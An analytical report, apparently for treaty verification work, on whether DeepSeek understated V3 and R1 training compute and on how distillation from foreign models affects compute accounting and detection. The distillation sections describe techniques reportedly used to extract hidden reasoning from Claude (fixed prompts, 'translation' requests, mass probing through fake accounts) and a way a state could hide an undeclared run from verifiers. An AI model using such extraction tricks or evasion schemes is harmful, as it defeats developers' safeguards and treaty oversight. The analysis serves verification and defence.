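The V3 report states that the total excludes earlier research and test runs. For example, DeepSeek tried 8-bit arithmetic on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters before using it to train V3, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company. V3's post-training also used reasoning examples from an internal R1-series model, and the V3 figures have no separate entry for training that model. So DeepSeek declared the compute of a final training run and said only that research compute was extra.

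The figure was low even for a final run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Meta had used about eight times as many chips for Llama 3 405B. Meta's run also took almost 12 times as much compute, yet V3 did better on benchmarks.

### The accusations of January 2025

The V3 report attracted little public attention until DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. American technology stocks fell sharply a week later, and by then people were attributing the $6 million figure to R1, although DeepSeek had published it for V3. McKenna (2025) collected the main objections for Fortune in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*.

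Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He said DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because US export controls kept the H100, a more advanced chip than the H800, from China. Elon Musk replied, "Obviously." Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s and put little trust in what Chinese companies said. McKenna reports no evidence from any of the three.

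Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, had a different complaint, and had evidence for it in DeepSeek's own statement about what the figure excluded. He accepted that a $6 million run could produce such a model, but only if the laboratory had already spent "hundreds of millions of dollars on prior research" and had access to much larger clusters. He also thought DeepSeek had needed OpenAI's models to train R1, which is an allegation of distillation.

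Commentators conflated four claims about DeepSeek's compute: that the final run was larger than the company said, that its total spending was far higher than $6 million, that it owned many more chips than it used for V3, and that some of its chips were restricted. Only a larger final run would make the declared compute false.

The claim about restricted chips concerns export law. If DeepSeek secretly trained V3 on H100s, its statement about hardware was false, but its compute figure could still be right. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but has slower connections between chips.

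### Checking the final run

Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI checked whether DeepSeek's numbers fitted together. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the 6 × N × D rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2.664 million GPU-hours. The declared run therefore averaged about 23 percent of the chips' peak speed over 55 days, which is near the bottom of the usual range for language models.

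If the declared chip-hours were correct, DeepSeek can't have done ten times the declared arithmetic, because the chips would have had to run at 230 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI was more puzzled by why the run had needed so many chip-hours, and found a likely answer in the network connecting the chips. V3 sends each token to eight "experts", or sub-networks, in each of 58 layers, and most of the experts sit on other chips. Sending the data to them once in each layer would have occupied the network for about 11 days in total. With the return trips and the backward pass included, communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by doing arithmetic while data was in transit and by limiting each token to experts on at most four machines, but the chips still spent much of their time below full speed.

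DeepSeek later reported 39 percent utilization in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, but this figure measures something different from Epoch AI's 23 percent. DeepSeek divided by the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 10^15 operations per second, and included the computation for attention, which the 6 × N × D rule leaves out. The same paper reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which agrees with the original report.

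*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to calculate a similar total of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. This is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation estimates the number of tokens with a rule of thumb, 20 per parameter, and counts all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters would give 0.74 trillion tokens, one twentieth of what DeepSeek reported. The formulas also don't show whether a run of this size could produce a model as good as V3.

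Epoch AI addressed that doubt. Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much compute as V3 and performed significantly worse. But it lacked several of V3's architectural improvements, some of which DeepSeek had already published with V2 earlier in 2024. Epoch AI suspected that DeepSeek's training data was also better, though it had less evidence for this. It found no sign of underreporting.

### Which numbers can an outsider check?

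Of the terms in 6 × N × D, anyone who downloads the model can work out N. Epoch AI did this for the experts by multiplying the dimensions in V3's configuration file:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion parameters

The other parts of the network contain the remaining 18 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. The file also shows that each token uses eight of the 256 experts plus one that all tokens share, so an outsider can count the active parameters too.

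The files give no such count for D, so outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for the 14.8 trillion tokens. The chip-hours don't provide independent support, because they also come from DeepSeek. The utilization that Epoch AI calculated is

utilization = 6 × N × D / (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 on 44.4 trillion tokens, three times as many as it declared, and used three times the declared chip-hours. If it had divided both numbers by three before publishing them, the factor would cancel and an outsider would still get 23 percent. The calculation can catch a developer who changes only one number, but not one who scales both by the same factor.

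DeepSeek's figures imply that each chip processed about 5.6 million tokens an hour. In principle, outside engineers with enough H800s could test whether that speed is realistic. DeepSeek has released its software for two of the hardest parts, 8-bit multiplication and communication between the model's experts. A successful test would support the number of tokens per hour but wouldn't show how many hours the run lasted.

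DeepSeek would have had some difficulty training on many times more tokens (D) than it reported. Meta's compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, close to DeepSeek's reported 14.8 trillion. If DeepSeek had understated D tenfold, it would have trained on 148 trillion tokens, which would have required far more text than Meta used or many repetitions of the same text. A threefold understatement would have required much less extra text or repetition, and a verifier couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary difference in efficiency by looking at scores.

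### R1's reinforcement learning

The original R1 paper gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, because a figure would show that DeepSeek had more chips than its story suggested. Epoch AI tried to reconstruct the figure from the training method. It assumed 8,000 training steps with 65,536 answers per step, each averaging 4,000 tokens. Generating a token and learning from it would take about 8 FLOP per active parameter, more than the usual 6 because V3's attention mechanism is expensive when it writes:

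8,000 × 65,536 × 4,000 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a fifth of V3's main run, and Epoch AI estimated the cost at around $1 million. The paper didn't state the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI took it from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that this number was the biggest source of uncertainty.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step over 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million answers in total. This is about one hundredth of the number Epoch AI had assumed. If Epoch AI's other assumptions are unchanged, its estimate falls to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

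The error could have changed the outcome of a case under the draft treaty, which would cap the post-training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate would have put R1-Zero at six times the cap, while the published settings put it at about one sixteenth of the cap. Epoch AI had considered that its figure for answers per step might be too high by a factor of two, but it was too high by a factor of 128.

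DeepSeek's cost fell much less than the amount of computation did. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, about a fifth of what $1 million would buy at $2 an hour. If its answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the chips ran at little more than 1 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI had dismissed even 5 percent as unrealistically low, but generating long answers uses chips inefficiently, and a later Epoch AI analysis assumed roughly 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning. Utilization would also be higher if the answers were longer, and DeepSeek allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer late in training. The numbers are therefore plausible, but a verifier might reasonably ask about them. A declaration should give both chip-hours and FLOP, because for this kind of training, estimating one from the other can be very misleading.

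The $294,000 covers R1-Zero, the production of fine-tuning examples, and the training of R1. It leaves out preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips and the training of V3, the model DeepSeek started from. Adding V3's declared run brings the total to about $5.9 million. Reports that DeepSeek built R1 for under $6 million were therefore roughly right about the final runs, although the figure they cited was for V3 alone. DeepSeek says the R1 work used 512 chips for less than 12 days. If that is true, Patel and colleagues were wrong about why the company had kept quiet.

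### Fifty thousand chips and a $6 million run

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. The companies had also ordered many H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. So Wang's number may have been right for Hopper chips in general but wrong for H100s. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They called the $6 million figure "wrong" as the cost of the model because it covered only the chip time for one training run.

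These estimates are consistent with DeepSeek's declaration. V3's 2,048 chips would be about 4 percent of the stock, occupied for less than two months. The rest could be used for experiments, answering users' questions and the hedge fund's trading. Comparing $1.6 billion with $5.6 million is misleading because the larger figure is the purchase price of equipment that lasts for years and serves many purposes, while the smaller is a notional rent for some of that equipment. The rent is also uncertain, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumed a lower price for computation and estimated V3's run at only $2.9 million.

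But if Patel and colleagues counted correctly, DeepSeek's H800s and H100s together could also have performed ten times V3's declared compute in the same 55 days. The company would have had to stop its other work on those chips and link machines that Patel and colleagues say were not all in one place. DeepSeek may therefore have been able to hide a run that large, but the estimate gives no reason to think it did.

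Total spending on research was almost certainly well above $6 million. The best comparison is Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took research spending on compute for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, from the companies' stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, likely chip utilization and the rental price of the chips. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

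| Company | Period of spending | Research and development spending on compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo models. Without them, the share falls to about 12 percent, although Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they couldn't remove the research behind those models from the total. They had expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, since followers can copy what already works and skip many experiments. Z.ai didn't fit that pattern, and three companies are too few to test it.

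If the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 was between 10 and 23 percent of DeepSeek's compute spending, the total would be roughly $26 million to $61 million. Baker's figure of hundreds of millions would require a share below 3 percent, or a total that includes buying chips and paying staff. This is only a rough guide, because DeepSeek released other models over the same period and may have divided its compute differently.

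These shares also can't be applied directly to FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting time. If final runs account for 10 percent of spending, they probably account for more than 10 percent of the FLOP. DeepSeek's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP could be exactly right under an agreement that counted each run separately, as the draft treaty does, but it might still be several times too low under one that counted all research.

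### What has come out since

Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* reported that investigators in the US Congress suspected DeepSeek had trained its model on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, many of them under export controls, that had reached China through Singapore. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said that customers with billing addresses in Singapore often wanted their chips delivered elsewhere.

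In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which investigates competition with China, described internal Nvidia records in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the records, V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training." The abstract of DeepSeek's own report contains the same sentence word for word, so the Nvidia employees who wrote the records may simply have copied DeepSeek's claim. Moolenaar also quoted a phrase about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) presented it as Nvidia's description, but it too appears in DeepSeek's report. Independent confirmation from Nvidia would have been valuable, because it supplied the chips and, according to the letter, its engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently.

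Still, the political argument had changed considerably by the time of the letter. Moolenaar now complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get nearly frontier performance out of H800s. That complaint only makes sense if the efficiency was real, and he didn't dispute the 2.788 million hours.

Other evidence concerns the hardware. The *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* paper says the network used for V3 could have supported 16,384 chips, but that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". That figure covers one cluster, not everything the company owned, so it doesn't contradict Patel and colleagues. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that traces in the weights of an earlier DeepSeek model match Hopper chips. The H800 and H100 are both Hoppers, so the match doesn't show which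 one DeepSeek used. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, reported that DeepSeek paused a funding round in July 2026 after leaked remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, about reliance on Nvidia chips. Nobody disputed that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia, and that dependence doesn't show how long the V3 run lasted.

### How suspicious were V3's scores?

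The methods for converting scores into compute apply to V3, which scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares V3 with two sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta released five months earlier. The calculation uses Ho and colleagues' average slope and sixfold annual rate of progress, and the spread between models that Mertens and colleagues measured.

| | Against Llama 3.1 70B | Against Llama 3.1 405B |
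|---|---|---|
| Meta's training compute (FLOP) | 6.6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Meta's index score | 125 | 128.5 |
| V3's implied ÷ declared compute | 14 | 35 |
| The same, after five months of progress | 7 | 17 |
| Accurately declared models that would look at least this efficient | 9% | 3% |
| Probability of a tenfold understatement, if 10% beforehand | 21% | 41% |

The scores alone would have justified some suspicion, but not a conclusion that DeepSeek had lied. The result also depends heavily on which of two Meta models is used as the reference, even though Meta released both at the same time. The 405-billion-parameter model gained little from its extra compute, so comparing V3 with it makes DeepSeek look much more suspicious. If the rate of progress is 20-fold a year, the excess falls to fourfold against the smaller model and tenfold against the larger.

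Meta was a convenient reference because it had published its compute. The leading American laboratories hadn't, so few people knew how efficient they were. Patel and colleagues noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that GPT-4o, which V3 had matched, was already seven months old. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. If so, people were surprised largely because they had compared V3 with an inefficient model whose compute was public. A verifier could make the same mistake if the most efficient developers withheld their compute figures.

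Later savings also make V3 look less exceptional. For example, Alibaba achieved an elevenfold saving with Qwen3-30B-A3B, although that figure depends on Alibaba's own token counts.

In almost two years, no known leak of logs, invoices or testimony has shown a larger V3 run. That counts slightly in DeepSeek's favor, since a false figure would have given employees and rival governments something to expose. But DeepSeek holds the records that could settle the matter, such as the cluster's job logs and the training data, and no outside inspector is known to have seen them.

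## How much capability can a state gain by distilling foreign models?

A model can be surprisingly good for its declared compute, even if the declaration is accurate, when it was distilled from another developer's model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer declares the compute used to train the student, but not the compute someone else used to train the teacher. Gavin Baker suspected that DeepSeek's R1 was distilled this way, and American companies and agencies have since accused most of China's leading AI developers of distillation.

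### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token actually came next. If a passage reads "she poured the milk into the glass", the update makes "glass" more likely and every other word less likely, including "cup". In classic distillation, the student sees the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 50 percent for "glass", 30 percent for "cup" and almost nothing for "engine". The student's error at that position is

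error = −Σ pᵢ × log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Each position therefore teaches the student which alternatives are reasonable, and how reasonable they are.

A state can get these probabilities from any open-weight model it downloads. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial interfaces to closed models don't expose enough of the probabilities. The term "distillation" now mostly refers to training on text that a stronger model wrote. At each position the student gets one token drawn from the teacher's distribution, so it needs more text to learn the same thing than it would with the probabilities.

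The teacher model's text is more useful if it includes the model's reasoning, which is why developers of closed models hide or summarize that reasoning. Distillers still try to get it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

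A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts or write exercises for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which would spare DeepSeek from building its own reward model. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) allegedly had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests.

The student model still needs its own compute for reinforcement learning, because it has to learn from its own attempts. An attempt written by Claude may be one the student would almost never have produced, and it doesn't show the mistakes the student tends to make. Lambert argues that this has made distillation harder to benefit from, now that the best models depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its compute to generate attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), written from inside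 Zyphra, a company that distills other models itself, similarly argues that distilled text mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning and that the big gains come afterwards.

That doesn't always make the student's own share large. DeepSeek reports that the R1 work took only about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3.

### When a teacher saves compute

The most thorough study of classic distillation is *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025). They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error from its size, the amount of text and the teacher's error.

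If a teacher model already exists, distillation lets a developer benefit from the compute spent on training it. Distillation then produces a better student than ordinary training does with the same student compute, up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Above that amount, ordinary training is at least as good. A low cap on training compute would tend to keep states in the range where distillation helps. If the budget must also cover training the teacher, and the teacher has no other use, ordinary training always produces the better model.

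A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past a certain point, its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate, and the student gets worse. Lambert reports a similar problem with text, where a particular teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason. Some students in the experiments had lower error than their teachers, so the teacher's ability isn't a strict limit on the student's.

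These results concern prediction error on ordinary English text. Companies that distill through an interface mostly want gains in reasoning, coding and tool use, and a verifier can't use the formula to estimate how large those gains are for a student model.

### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation of distillation after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing its interface protections to take hidden reasoning traces. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that distillers had targeted them, and that Google described a case involving 100,000 queries.

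Anthropic's figures were much larger. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three companies. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to senators dated June 10, accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for a bigger campaign. By September, Anthropic had raised the figures again and added more companies. Its counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

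| Anthropic's statement | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
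| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The US government adopted the charge in a White House memo of April 23, 2026, which described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. On September 8, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of their strategy, as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

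The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later also accused SenseTime of training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Some Western readers were also unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic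 had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over the books it trained on.

Anthropic's attributions are fairly specific. It says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic has a commercial interest and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Reuters provides more independent support. It reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese organizations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train competitors (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). It seems safe to conclude that large-scale distillation happened, though not that every figure is right.

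Anthropic says that in some of the exchanges, Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A verifier who tests a state's model through its public interface could therefore be measuring a foreign model, and would infer a great deal of compute that the state never used. If the model's weights are published, the verifier can avoid this risk by running the model without a network connection.

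### The dispute over the effect

In February, Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It argued that observers who don't know this mistake the advances for innovation and wrongly conclude that export controls have failed. It added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

In response, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. So the text could have improved the two companies' post-training, but Lambert doubted that it was crucial or that anyone could easily measure its effect on how far China lags behind. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were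 too few to matter.

Both the quantities and the token estimate now look doubtful. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek covers only two weeks but is 80 times the February count, so "negligible" no longer fits if the new count is right and much of the traffic was for training. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 26 percent of V3's training tokens. However, the joint advisory describes billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Read literally, that is on the order of a thousand tokens per exchange, which would reduce the February total to about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

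The quality of the text also matters. Lambert argues in Interconnects that a company without a training pipeline for some skill can gain a lot in that skill from a modest amount of a leader's output, which partly supports Anthropic's position. His example from early 2026 is Claude's ability to carry out long tasks with tools. A verifier should therefore expect distillation to improve some skills more than others.

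A developer's progress after losing access to its teacher is better evidence of how much it gains from distillation than token counts are. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that foreign output was important to Z.ai's plans. But the company released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, so it could make progress without GLM-5.5. The article also reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas chips. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that compute matters at least as much to these companies as teachers do.

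People also disagree about how good a distilled model can become. The White House memo says that distilled models don't match the original's full performance but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If so, a verifier could expose the shortfall with a wider range of tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. Lambert likewise points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

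A state may also keep benefiting after it loses access to the teacher. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation improves a follower's starting point for its next models. A state could use a distilled model to write training data, grade answers and help with research, so a later model might benefit from the foreign teacher without being trained on any of the teacher's output.

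### Measured gains

No one seems to have published a controlled measurement at near the scale of these campaigns. Anthropic says its own experiments showed "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but gives no numbers. The public experiments are small, and their results depend heavily on what the student model could already do.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama's score rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, compared with 3 percent for a version trained only on questions and answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored between 12 and 16 percent after training on the reasoning, compared with 11 percent for the version trained only on questions and answers. Llama's initial GSM8K score was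 probably so low because it failed to present its answers in the expected form, so the 50-point gain likely overstates how much mathematics it learned.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distilling it less effective for some skills, though not all. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defenses while distilling one of Alibaba's Qwen models into another. Removing the reasoning made distillation less than half as effective on a mathematics benchmark. No other combination of defense and benchmark reduced its effectiveness by more than 7 percent.

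Distillation produces smaller gains in student models that already perform reasonably well. In *Caliber* (2026), an attacker sent 12,042 queries to an interface that returned the teacher's scores for the possible answers. Three language models trained on the results improved by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closest to isolating what a closed teacher adds on long tasks. The student could consult a stronger model during training but not during testing. It succeeded on 59.8 percent of tasks on average across five domains, compared with 52.1 percent when it learned only from its own unassisted successes, so access to the teacher added 7.7 points. The experiment also supports Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning, because a student that simply imitated its consulted responses reached 55.4 percent, less than the 59.8 percent reached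 by the student that learned from its own attempts.

Distillation and reinforcement learning also work better together than either does alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained small models on the same problems with each method. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. This fits Beren's description of distilled text as preparation for the later stage.

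A verifier can roughly convert these gains into compute. If scores on these benchmarks rise with compute about as fast as scores on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a gain of 3.1 to 7.7 points is equivalent to using 1.5 to 4.4 times the training compute. Suppose a state honestly declares a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's cap, and its model gains 7.7 points from distilling a foreign model. It would perform like a model trained with 2.6 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a verifier who ignored the distillation would wrongly conclude that the state had broken the cap.

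The real effect could be much larger, since Alibaba's alleged campaign involved over 12,000 times as many exchanges as the *Caliber* experiment had queries, but it could also level off long before reaching that scale. The verifier shouldn't simply add an allowance for distillation to the usual margin of error. Many models in Mertens and colleagues' data had probably learned from stronger ones, so the spread they measured already reflects some distillation. Comparing the suspect model with others known to have had similar teachers would avoid counting the effect twice.

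### Whose compute should count?

Busbridge and colleagues write the cost of distillation as a sum in which the teacher's share is optional. In simplified form:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_out + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student on D_S tokens. The second is the compute used to run the teacher on the D_out tokens it processes or generates for the student, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher on D_T tokens. The researchers leave out the second or third term when someone else supplies that compute or when many students share it. An agreement on compute would also have to decide when to count these terms, and neither the laws nor the draft treaty seems to settle this for a foreign teacher. The EU's recital on synthetic data covers generating the data, but not training the model that generated it.

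In a hypothetical example, a state trains a student model with 20 billion active parameters on 5.4 trillion tokens. A foreign teacher model wrote 400 billion of those tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. We assume that it writes 100 trillion tokens for all its users over its lifetime.

| What the agreement counts | Total (FLOP) | Compared with a cap of 10^24 |
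|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6.5 × 10^23 | Below |
| The same, plus writing the teacher's text | 8.1 × 10^23 | Below |
| The same, plus a proportional share of the teacher's training | 8.8 × 10^23 | Below |
| The same, but with all of the teacher's training | 1.9 × 10^25 | 19 times the cap |

Including all of the teacher's training in the total would be unworkable, even though it would make the total a better guide to capability, which the cap is meant to limit. Leading developers don't publish their training compute, so the state would have to declare a number it doesn't know. Every student of the same teacher would also be assigned the same 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a state could break the cap by fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. Counting a proportional share avoids this second problem but changes the total too little to be worth the trouble.

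The compute used to run the teacher is different if the state runs an open-weight model on its own chips, because an inspector could check that compute and it can be large. For classic distillation over 5 trillion tokens, running the teacher would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap and more than three times as much as training the student. Leaving it out would exempt most of the compute from the cap. If a foreign company runs the teacher, the state uses none of its own chips for this step. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", and the description fits a state with money but few chips that buys tokens abroad.

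A workable agreement would probably count everything computed on a state's own chips and require the state to name its teacher models and the number of tokens it took from each. The verifier could then judge the student against other distilled models. This declaration would be awkward for a state whose companies got the text through fake accounts, because it would amount to admitting that they did. The teachers' developers or their governments would have to limit access, though nobody can withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

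Exempting a foreign teacher's training also gives a state a cover story for a secret run of its own. It could train a large teacher in an undeclared facility, distill it into a small declared student and attribute the student's abilities to Claude or GPT. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the student's error depended on the teacher only through the teacher's own error, regardless of the teacher's size or how much text it was trained on. The verifier therefore can't tell from the student's overall score whether its teacher was a legal foreign model or a secret domestic one. The verifier would need evidence of which model the student learned from, such as access logs from the supposed teacher's developer or traces of that teacher in the student's answers.

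## Can distillation be recognised in a finished model?

Researchers can often identify a small student model's teacher from the student's outputs. They know much less about frontier models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data. A verifier would want to test for distillation when a state attributes a surprisingly good model to a foreign teacher, or denies having used one.

### Wrong names and similar answers

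The best-known clue is that a model names another company when asked who made it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, searched for such mistakes systematically. They started with 50 prompts about details such as a model's developer, team and location, and had a program keep rewriting the prompts that worked best. Another model judged whether each answer contradicted the facts. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

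On a strict count, DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as some other known model in 25 percent of attempts. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so in 29 percent before post-training and 8 percent after it, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B went from 21 percent to zero. So developers can easily remove this possible sign of distillation through training. It may also appear without deliberate distillation, because a base model can learn to identify itself as ChatGPT from web pages that quote ChatGPT.

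Lee and colleagues also had a model rate from 1 to 5 how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's. The table also includes a simpler measure, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words.

| Model | Rated similarity to GPT-4o | Word-pair overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.14 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 | 0.233 |
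| phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Doubao | 3.72 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |

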